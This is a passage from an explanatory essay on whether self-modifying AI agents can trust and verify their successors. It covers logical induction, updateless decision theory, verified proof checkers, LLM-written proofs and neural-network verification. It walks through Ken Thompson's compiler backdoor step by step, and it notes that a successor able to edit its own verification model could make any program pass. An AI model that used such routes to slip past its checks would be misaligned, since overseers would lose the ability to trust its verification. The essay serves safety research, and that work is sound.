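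Reflection fails when the expert is unsure what its own probabilities should be. Dorst and colleagues describe a case with two possible worlds, $a$ and $b$. The expert gives $a$ a probability of 0.7 if $a$ is the real world and 0.4 if $b$ is. Anyone who learns that the expert's probability is 0.7 can infer that $a$ is real, and so should give it a probability of 1, not 0.7. This matters for self-modification because a program with limited computing time will rarely be certain what its own reasoning ought to conclude.

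A common repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. However, this permits deference to an expert that, of two possible worlds, always gives the real one a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Such an expert would work out which world is real if it learned its own opinions, but anyone who bet on its actual opinions would always lose.

Dorst and colleagues propose instead that an agent defers to an expert if, for *any* decision, it would rather use the expert's probabilities than its own. They prove this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than its own. They also distinguish deferring on every question from deferring on only some, as when someone trusts a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

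The greenhouse agent can therefore defer to its successor's predictions about frost without deferring to the successor's goals. In this account of deference, the agent combines the expert's probabilities with its own utilities, but a successor that takes over uses its own probabilities and utilities.

### An agent's probabilities about its own probabilities

To trust a later version of itself, an agent has to form beliefs about its own beliefs, and here self-reference returns. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way round this by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can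 contain a symbol for the probabilities that an agent assigns to its sentences. These can satisfy the following principle for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P\big(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}\big) = 1.$$

If the agent's probability for $\varphi$ lies strictly between two values, the agent is certain that it does.

To see how this avoids the paradox, let $G$ be the sentence "the agent's probability for $G$ is below 0.5":

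1. If $P(G)$ were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this. That is what $G$ states, so $P(G)$ would be 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If $P(G)$ were above 0.5, the agent would be certain of that and so certain that $G$ is false. $P(G)$ would then be 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So $P(G)$ is exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that the figure lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 0.5, but it is unsure whether the figure is below 0.5.

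The agent thus knows its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but not exactly. If the principle required exact knowledge, the agent would be certain that $P(G) = 0.5$ and therefore that $G$ is false, and the paradox would return.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a companion post, notes that the theorem proves such probabilities exist but doesn't show how to compute them. The principle also concerns the agent's current beliefs and doesn't imply that a later version's beliefs will be more accurate. The system does not fully escape the procrastination paradox either.

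*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with later beliefs, using an algorithm that can be run, though far too slowly for practical use. Each day the algorithm gives sentences prices between 0 and 1, which serve as its probabilities. Each can be thought of as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount. It doesn't have to work out every consequence of its beliefs, but it must eventually correct any mistake that an efficient trader could keep exploiting.

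Their self-trust theorem says, roughly, that

$$P_n\big(\varphi_n \mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $P_n$ gives the prices on day $n$, and $f(n)$ is a later day. For example, today's inductor might give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. If it supposes that its later self will give this claim more than 0.9, its own conditional probability should be at least about 0.9. Otherwise a trader could buy shares cheaply today, on condition that the later price exceeds 0.9, and then sell them at that price. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that takes effect gradually, which keeps out sentences like $G$.

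The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall tends to zero as $n$ grows, but the theorem gives no date by which it must be small. A logical inductor would still be one if its first million days of prices were replaced with arbitrary numbers. An agent that has to approve a successor on day 1,000 therefore can't conclude from the theorem that its trust on that day is justified. The theorem also doesn't apply to goals or to a separately written program, since it covers only the beliefs of later states of the same inductor.

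### An agent that has no reason to change itself

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues add a goal and a decision rule. Their agent uses *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. For each observation, the agent chooses the response with the highest expected utility according to the prior it held before observing anything.

The reason for this unusual rule is that agents who update can have an incentive to modify themselves. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth

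$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 100 = 45$$

dollars. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that updates refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the flip, it would turn itself into one that pays. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

The simplest version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Assuming that only outward behaviour affects utility, Demski and colleagues show that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because some other policy produces the same behaviour without it. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and so never has to trust a later self.

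UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing otherwise, and it knows which attempt it is on. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, then the expected value of red is \$4 and that of green is \$2, so it presses red. Such an agent might well want to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to exclude these cases.

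The main theorem makes five assumptions. Let $m$ be a self-modifying response to the present observation:

- *Limited self-modification*: $m$ fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: $m$ is worth exactly as much as pretending to carry out $m$ while having a policy that already includes the fixed response.
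- *Faith in joint argmax*: the agent considers the best pair of responses to the two observations. It expects to do at least as well if it leaves the second response to "whatever the calculation of the best pair selects" as if it named that response itself.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the second response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose its second response by the UDT rule, though it need not know which response this will be.

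For the proof, write $V(a)$ for the prior expected utility of response $a$ to the present observation, and $V(a,b)$ for that of giving response $a$ now and $b$ to the other observation. Let $\hat m$ be the pretended version of $m$, and let $c$ be the response that $m$ fixes. In the maxima below, $a$ ranges over responses that don't modify the agent:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(m) &= V(\hat m, c) && \text{(fairness)}\\
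&\le \max_{a,b} V(a,b) && \text{(meaning of the maximum)}\\
&\le \max_a V(a,\ \text{the second half of the best pair}) && \text{(faith in joint argmax)}\\
&= \max_a V(a,\ \text{what the UDT rule selects}) && \text{(action coordination)}\\
&= \max_a V(a) && \text{(knowledge of the procedure)}
\end{aligned}$$

So $m$ is worth no more than the best response that leaves the agent alone.

Suppose the greenhouse agent itself now has the better forecast. In the morning it could rewire itself to heat whenever the forecast is frost, which would be worth 9.02. But it expects its evening self to choose the best response anyway, which is also worth 9.02, so it has no reason to make the change.

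The theorem shows that under these assumptions the agent would not prefer to change itself, but it doesn't give the agent a way to inspect a program and certify it. The agent never reads any code, and the theorem assumes that the agent is certain how its later self will decide. If someone offers it a separately written program, the agent first has to find out whether that program uses the same rule, prior and utility function. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent making a modification that it considers exactly as good as leaving itself alone.

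Stability also doesn't show that the prior is good. In a thought experiment of Demski's, an agent starts out assigning a 50 per cent probability to living in a world run by lizards, who reward agents for behaving as if they updated. If the reward is \$1,000, refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging is worth \$500 by this prior, and paying is worth only \$22.50. The agent keeps refusing even after it clearly sees that it lives on Earth. Refusing is still the right policy according to its prior, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

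### Agents that don't know what they will conclude

Demski and colleagues say that faith in joint argmax is a rather strong assumption, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The assumption nearly breaks the rule that an agent should not have to foresee its successor's choices, because the agent must estimate the value of those choices as well as if it had foreseen them.

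Without this faith, even a small doubt can make the agent want to rewire itself. Suppose the greenhouse agent is certain that its evening self will apply the UDT rule, but hasn't worked out what the rule will recommend after a forecast of frost. It gives a 10 per cent chance to "don't heat" and doesn't treat that recommendation as evidence that not heating would be better. Leaving the decision to its evening self is then worth about 8.82, while rewiring itself to heat is worth 9.02, so it will rewire itself even though its evening self might have chosen to heat anyway.

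A *logically omniscient* agent, which already knows every consequence of its beliefs, would not have this doubt. But it could also work out its own response to every observation, so it would not need to take anything on trust. A successor might have more evidence but could never reason better, so assuming logical omniscience removes one of the main reasons for building a successor.

The theorem also needs a coherent prior, with consistent probabilities even for statements about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's framework for this, but concede that it isn't computationally feasible. Using a logical inductor instead causes two problems:

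- An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would keep acting on them.
- The agent's growing knowledge of mathematics has to count as part of what it observes, so its policy must assign an action to each complete state of belief. At any time the inductor has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that listed all those prices would be far longer than any of them.

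They outline possible solutions but conjecture, rather than prove, that these would lead to a more realistic theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a more recent web note that has not been peer reviewed, tries to weaken the assumption. It first shows that if the agent's faith is off by $\varepsilon$, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most $\varepsilon$, as in the greenhouse, where the doubt was worth about 0.2. It then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and learns what each pair of responses is worth. The note argues that if this agent keeps trying every pair, but less and less often, its *average* preference for modifying itself tends to zero.

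The average error can tend to zero even if the agent never stops making errors. If the agent wrongly preferred a modification by 1 unit on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 such errors in the first million rounds, but the average would be only 0.001. A single error could be enough to replace the agent permanently. In the note, the agent can learn without carrying out irreversible modifications. By fairness, it can instead try the pretended version of a modification together with the response that the modification would have fixed. But the rewards must not drift over time, and each modification may still change only one response. According to the note, its argument would have to be rewritten for a successor with a separate inductor, so the result does not yet cover an agent that builds a different reasoner.

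In a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), Demski relaxes a different assumption. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. In the later paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that lifts a heavy crate might drop it on its own computer and so modify itself without choosing to. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

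### Does it matter when the agent decides?

Some fairness assumption is unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same. Everitt and colleagues' modification independence played a similar role. Demski and colleagues regard it as fair for the world to punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Fine-grained fairness is a stronger assumption, because it also treats fixing a response now as equivalent to choosing the same response later.

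Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which the two differ. The example concerns evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game for them. Each program can pay \$1 to send the other side \$10. Alice can install a program that never pays or an updateless program that uses her prior. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does, but two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike.

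Alice's updateless program would pay. It calculates that paying costs \$1 and brings a 50 per cent chance of \$10, an expected gain of \$4, while refusing brings nothing. But Alice believes that *her* choice of program provides no evidence about Bob's side. If she expects Bob's updateless program to pay, she expects \$5 from his side whatever she installs. Her expected total is then \$4 with the updateless program and \$5 with one that never pays, so she installs the latter.

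A forum commenter discussing Demski's proposal for an "open-minded" updateless agent, which may revise its prior as it learns, used this argument to suggest that UDT probably isn't stable under self-modification either. The later agent's choice may correlate with facts that the earlier agent's choice did not, and the earlier agent then has no reason to want its successor to act on those correlations.

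The objection is to the theorem's assumption of fine-grained fairness, not to its proof. Installing the program that never pays is worth \$5 to Alice, but a policy of refusing to pay when the time comes is worth nothing by the updateless calculation. The first line of the proof requires these two values to be equal.

Demski replied that ruling out the counterexample does require the big assumption that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He thought one should expect to need such an assumption, because the time at which an agent settles on a response is a detail of how it thinks, not of what it does. The commenter doubted that the assumption is usually true. When a person programs an early AI to take some action, that decision probably correlates mostly with the decisions of other people. If a superintelligence makes the same decision a thousand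 years later, its choice probably correlates mostly with those of other superintelligences.

Demski thinks it is useful to ask under what conditions a decision theory preserves itself, rather than whether it always does. If UDT fails to preserve itself in a case like this but still chooses a reasonable successor for the situation, he would count that as a success.

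## Verification that has been carried out by machine

Researchers have worked out some of the logical constructions in *proof assistants*, programs that help people write formal proofs and check every step, so these constructions run on computers. The agents in the theorems about expected utility have not been implemented. Most of the proof assistant projects verify or replace a proof checker rather than a whole agent. They are still useful evidence, because Löb's theorem causes the most trouble when an agent tries to replace the part of itself that checks proofs.

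### Proving that a logic's theorems are true

HOL4 is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), used to formalise mathematics and verify programs. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used it to prove sentences of the form "if HOL proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". Agent A needed sentences like these about its own system but could not obtain them.

The method keeps two copies of the logic apart. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. *Inner HOL* is a description of the same logic, written as definitions in outer HOL. The argument has three steps:

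1. Suppose inner HOL proves $\varphi$. HOL's rules are sound, so $\varphi$ is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every collection of objects that satisfies its axioms.
2. In one particular model, the symbols of inner HOL stand for copies of the things they stand for in outer HOL.
3. So if $\varphi$ is true in that model, $\varphi$ is true.

Kumar and others had already proved the soundness theorem for the first step. The new work was in the second step, for which Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that breaks a formula into pieces and, starting from the smallest, proves that each piece's inner and outer meanings agree. The program has about 1,800 lines, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

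The model has to be large enough to hold a copy of everything that $\varphi$ mentions, and HOL can't prove that such a large collection exists. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had earlier shown that if HOL contains a model of set theory, it also contains a model of HOL. The inaccessible cardinal is a simpler assumption, and it implies that the model of set theory exists.

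With this assumption, HOL4 can prove "if HOL proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" even when $\varphi$ is false, in which case the statement amounts to "HOL does not prove $\varphi$". Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the proof uses an axiom that inner HOL lacks. The first greenhouse agent, which used $T_2$ to trust a successor that used $T_1$, was in the same position.

That chain of agents ended when the axioms ran out, and the same would happen here. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If every update has to keep the old replacement routine, one use of the principle is enough. If an update may bring a new routine that also relies on proofs, the principle is needed again inside inner HOL, which lacks the extra axiom.

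They solve this by *model polymorphism*, which counts the remaining levels of trust much as the number $\kappa$ did. Let $\text{LCA}(t)$ mean that there are $t$ inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let $\text{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that system $v$, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. The original system $v_0$ installs $v$ only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of

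$$\text{for every } t,\; \text{LCA}(t) \to \text{Safe}(t,v).$$

From the existence of this proof, outer HOL can conclude

$$\text{for every } t,\; \text{LCA}(t+1) \to \text{Safe}(t,v).$$

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the proof did. But if every $v$ that $v_0$ may install is safe for $t$ updates, then $v_0$ is safe for $t+1$, so

$$\text{for every } t,\; \text{LCA}(t+1) \to \text{Safe}(t+1,v_0).$$

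Ordinary verification covers the case with no updates. Together, these results give $v_0$ exactly the guarantee that it requires of its successors, so a successor can use the same kind of replacement routine with the same kind of justification.

Concluding that $v_0$ is safe for any number of updates requires accepting $\text{LCA}(t)$ for every $t$. That assumption is consistent if a *Mahlo cardinal* exists, which is larger than the cardinals $\text{LCA}(t)$ assumes. Set theorists work with such assumptions, but they have no proof in ordinary mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reasoning and left the self-replacing system to future work.

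### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa, which Jared Davis wrote for a doctorate in 2009, really does replace part of itself. Its kernel consists of 1,700 lines in the programming language Lisp and begins with a checker that accepts only fully detailed proofs. A command called `switch` installs a new checker. As Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain, the kernel obeys this command only if the current checker has accepted a proof of the *fidelity claim*:

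$$\text{the new checker accepts } x \text{ as a proof of } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } p \text{ that the original checker accepts as a proof of } \varphi.$$

For example, the original checker has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". A proof has to add the line "not A or A" and combine it with "A or B". The second checker allows the swap in one step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and adds the missing lines, and proved that the original checker always accepts the result. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that nobody has to run the function to generate the detailed proof, since Davis proved that it exists.

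Milawa goes through eleven levels like this, because a direct justification of the last checker would be far too long. Davis and Myreen measured how the levels affect the proof of one theorem, about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions:

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof, in millions of memory cells | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules | Construction failed after using 25 GB | – |
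| 2 | Simple logical steps | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | Splitting a problem into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 9 | Rewriting expressions | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining proof strategies | 27 | 3 minutes |

The whole sequence involves 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proofs, and takes five days to run on a Lisp system that Davis and Myreen verified. The step to level 2 alone needs 1.7 gigabytes.

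Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the fidelity claim only compares what two checkers accept. An agent avoids it in the same way when it installs a faster but equivalent proof checker. The limitation is that the last checker, though faster, has no new axioms and can prove nothing that the first could not have proved with enough time and memory. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker is sound. This could admit stronger checkers, but it would need large cardinals again.

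Fidelity to the original checker is also worthless if the original is wrong. If Milawa's logic were unsound, it might allow a proof of a false fidelity claim, and Milawa would then install a checker that accepts everything. Davis and Myreen therefore used HOL4 to prove that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it, and that their Lisp system of 8,200 machine instructions executes the kernel correctly. From these results they derived a theorem that Milawa, running on this system, never proves a false statement, whichever checkers its users install. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the proof is in HOL, which is stronger than Milawa's logic.

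The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. The kernel creates both from the same definition. If they could differ, an agent might prove one program safe and install a different one.

### Checkers verified in their own logic

Milawa's assurance comes from a stronger system. No stronger system is available within the family of HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has about 400 lines. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison used HOL Light itself to verify a detailed model of that kernel, leaving out the rules for making definitions. Because Gödel's work limits what a system can prove about itself, he proved two results that each fall short of full self-verification. HOL can prove the consistency of a weaker HOL that lacks the axiom of infinity, and HOL with an extra axiom can prove the consistency of ordinary HOL.

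Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the rules for definitions and produced a working kernel that provably follows the logic. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, calls this formalisation Candle, which is also the name of the verified proof checker that grew out of it. The kernel is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source program does. HOL4 checked that proof too, so the guarantee extends from the logic to the machine code. The guarantee is conditional because the soundness proof assumes a large enough universe of sets.

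MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does something similar for Rocq, a proof assistant in which propositions are types and proofs are programs. Its developers wrote a type checker for a large part of Rocq's logic and verified it in Rocq. The correctness proof assumes *strong normalisation*, which means that every well-typed program finishes, in whatever order its steps run. The checker depends on this because it sometimes has to run the programs inside two types to see whether the types are equal, and it might run forever if one of those programs did.

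Strong normalisation means that every proof finishes when run. Rocq can't prove this property for its whole logic if that logic is consistent. Given strong normalisation, any proof of a false statement would reduce to a proof in simplest form, and no such simplest proof exists. Proving strong normalisation in Rocq would therefore let Rocq prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. MetaRocq's developers assume strong normalisation and prove the checker correct on that basis.

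Such verification protects well against programming errors. For a self-modifying agent, this covers the common case in which the logic is fine but someone has made a mistake while rewriting the code. It should not reassure anyone who doubts the logic, because an inconsistent logic would also "verify" its own checker.

Running a successor raises a different problem from trusting it. In a language like Wadler's, every program halts, but the standard argument says that such a language can't express its own interpreter. Suppose $u(c,x)$ runs the program with code $c$ on input $x$, and define

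$$d(x) = u(x,x)+1.$$

If $c$ is the code of $d$, then $d(c) = u(c,c)+1 = d(c)+1$, which is impossible for a program that halts. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg nevertheless published a self-interpreter for one such language, System F$\omega$, in 2016. In their scheme, the type of a program's code records the program's own type. In the definition of $d$, $x$ is both a piece of code and an input to the program it encodes, so its type would have to contain itself. F$\omega$ has no such types, so the type checker rejects $d$ and the contradiction never arises.

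An agent written in F$\omega$ could therefore run new planners written in F$\omega$ without losing the guarantee that they halt. But Brown and Palsberg's interpreter only runs code that is already known to be well typed. It doesn't type-check a candidate planner that arrives as plain text, and it doesn't prove inside F$\omega$ that all F$\omega$ programs halt. People have to prove that outside F$\omega$. The guarantee also doesn't cover the planners' goals.

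### The cost of proof

For decades the practical obstacle to verification was labour. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract description of the system allows. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, compared with about two to design and write the system. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that experts verifying software by hand still need years. A self-modifying agent could hardly work this way, because it needs a new proof for every change.

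Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, claims that language models have removed this obstacle. The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed many different inputs to a piece of software in the hope of making it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. According to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the work went as follows:

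1. Anthropic's model Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications.
2. It wrote proofs that the compiled code meets them.
3. Rocq checked the proofs.
4. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version correct.

The proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. One bug, in a program that decodes images, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

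*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but Claude did not necessarily prove 900 times as much. Machine-written proofs can be long-winded, and never crashing is a much weaker property than meeting a full specification. Like type soundness, it allows a program to give the wrong answer.

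Anthropic also acknowledges several limits. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs that run on RISC-V processors and contain all the library code they need. They also rely on a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A verified library may still have bugs outside the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. These results are Anthropic's account of its own model. The proofs don't depend on Claude's reliability, since Rocq would reject an invalid one. But Claude also wrote the specifications, and Rocq can't check whether a specification faithfully expresses the original test.

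Other evidence suggests that proofs have become easier to produce. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens (short pieces of text). The proof assistant Lean checked the result, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Software rarely has an independently written specification that can be used for a similar comparison.

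The fourth step in Claude's procedure matters most for a self-modifying agent, because the agent must repeatedly change a program and prove the new version correct. If this still takes little effort for stronger properties, the old objection that the proofs would take too much effort becomes much weaker.

### What people still have to trust

Because Anthropic and Theorem prove things about compiled code, they don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how dangerous such trust can be. An attacker proceeds in three steps:

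1. Change a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that logs users in. Also make it add both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
2. Compile this altered compiler and install the result.
3. Restore the original source code, so that no trace of the changes remains in it.

When anyone compiles the compiler's clean source code, the installed compiler adds the changes again. The flaw passes from each compiler to the next, although nobody reading the source code would find anything wrong with it.

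A self-modifying agent faces the same danger if it checks its successor's source code but relies on existing tools to compile it. Checking the machine code helps only if the property being checked rules out the flaw. A login program that accepts a secret password exits normally, so it would pass the test that Anthropic and Theorem used.

Besides the axioms, the proof checker and the model of the computer, the trusted base of a verified successor includes at least:

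- the statement of the theorem, with every definition it uses;
- the software and hardware on which the proof checker runs;
- the tools that connect the program in the proof with the program that runs, including the installer.

The Ethereum Foundation publishes a list of this kind for its proofs about SP1, software that lets people confirm that a program ran correctly. The list includes the official description of RISC-V processors and the tools that translate parts of SP1 into Lean.

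A mistake in any of these places can leave a program with bugs even when its proof is valid. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. He found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. Keles thinks that verifying compiled code solves only a small part of this problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux are still large and also need checking. He adds that even seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert turned out to have bugs after extensive peer review.

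Verifying more components shrinks the trusted base but never empties it. Davis and Myreen's theorem covers Milawa down to its machine code, but HOL4 checked the theorem, and HOL4 depends on a compiler of its own. Milawa also needs about 200 lines of unverified C to start. Checking the same proof with different checkers is a good precaution, because a flaw like Thompson's compiler backdoor would have to be subtle to survive in several independent systems. Davis and Myreen wrote in 2015 that such cross-checking was difficult for proofs of tens of thousands of lines, so it may also be difficult for the new, much longer proofs.

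A self-modifying agent also has to protect its trusted base. If a successor is allowed to edit the description of the processor, it can make almost any program pass verification.

### What a learned agent lacks

All these programs have readable code. The part of Milawa's second checker that accepts the swap from "A or B" to "B or A" is about a dozen lines long, and its author can explain the purpose of each line. The steps of the proof come from those explanations. The specifications, such as "accepts only what the original checker could prove" and "never crashes", each fit in one sentence and are easy to translate into logic.

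If an agent has learned its behaviour from data, its decisions depend on billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted. Nobody chose any of these numbers for a reason that could become a step in a proof. We can write down exactly what the network computes, because it is arithmetic, but nobody knows how to express a property such as "still aims to win at chess" as a formula about those numbers.

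Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a given reply. Its developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof takes up about 19 megabytes and someone else can check it in 17 seconds, but producing it makes each processor about 72 times less efficient. The developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. An agent could use such a proof to confirm that the successor now running is the one it approved, but not that the successor has the right goal.

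## Checks tried on learning systems

A neural network has no part labelled "goal", so an agent can't freeze such a part, give it a type, or compare it with the same part of a successor. Retraining may also change every parameter at once. Most work on verifying networks therefore aims only to determine what outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs.

### Bounding what a network can output

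Suppose a tiny network decides whether to heat the greenhouse. Two sensors supply the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a+b-3), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

It turns the heating on if $y$ is positive. We want to prove that it does so whenever $a$ is between 2 and 3 and $b$ is between 0 and 1.

*Bound propagation* pushes these ranges through the network one step at a time. It is a form of abstract interpretation, like the analysis of the agent's budget:

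1. $a-b$ lies between 1 and 3, and so does $h_1$.
2. $a+b-3$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. So $y$ lies between 0 and 3.

This just fails, because it doesn't rule out $y=0$. The third step combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no input produces both. We can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If $a+b \le 3$, then $h_2 = 0$, so $y = a-b$, which is at least 1.
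- If $a+b > 3$, then $y = (a-b)-(a+b-3) = 3-2b$, which is also at least 1.

Each unit in a neural network that may be either on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 300 such units give up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of this size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Still, a computer could always solve the problem eventually, which is not true of the questions covered by Rice's theorem.

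Modern verifiers compute tighter bounds and split cases only when necessary. Benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such programs, have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

The properties in these benchmarks are mostly local. A typical one is that every picture differing from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel gets the same label. Proving this covers a vast number of pictures near that photograph, but none near a different one. A network with only a few inputs, such as the one for collision avoidance, is easier to check because a manageable number of ranges can cover every input it will receive, but chess has far too many possible positions to check a chess network this way.

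### Turning an explanation into a proof

Someone who understands how a network works can sometimes prove more about it with less computation. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, testing every input takes about 16.8 million runs.

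According to the explanation, the network pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. The proof turns both parts into inequalities about the weights. It sets a lower bound on how strongly the network favours the larger of two numbers and an upper bound on how much everything else in the network could interfere. The network must answer correctly on any input where the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so counting those inputs gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

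Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the networks worked, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was small irregularities in the weights that fit no explanation. A proof has to assume the worst about each one, and these worst cases add up even if the irregularities' actual effects would nearly cancel.

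The 151 networks started from different random weights, so the proof strategies didn't depend on one particular set of weights. An agent could therefore rerun a strategy on a retrained successor instead of devising a new one. But this works only if the successor solves the problem in the same way, and a real improvement may involve solving it differently. The task is also unusually easy to verify because "the largest number" has an exact definition. Later work by Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to a harder kind of layer, in networks that do modular addition, but these networks are also tiny.

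### Accepting only small changes

An agent could avoid analysing its whole successor if it knew the successor was close enough to a program already known to be safe. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) proposes a check for this closeness and argues that ordinary classifiers cannot do the same job.

Consider an endless series of proposed changes. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the check accepts the $n$th change if that change is unsafe, and let $t_n$ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires

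$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n t_n = \infty.$$

The first condition gives the agent a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change, and the second lets it keep accepting safe ones forever.

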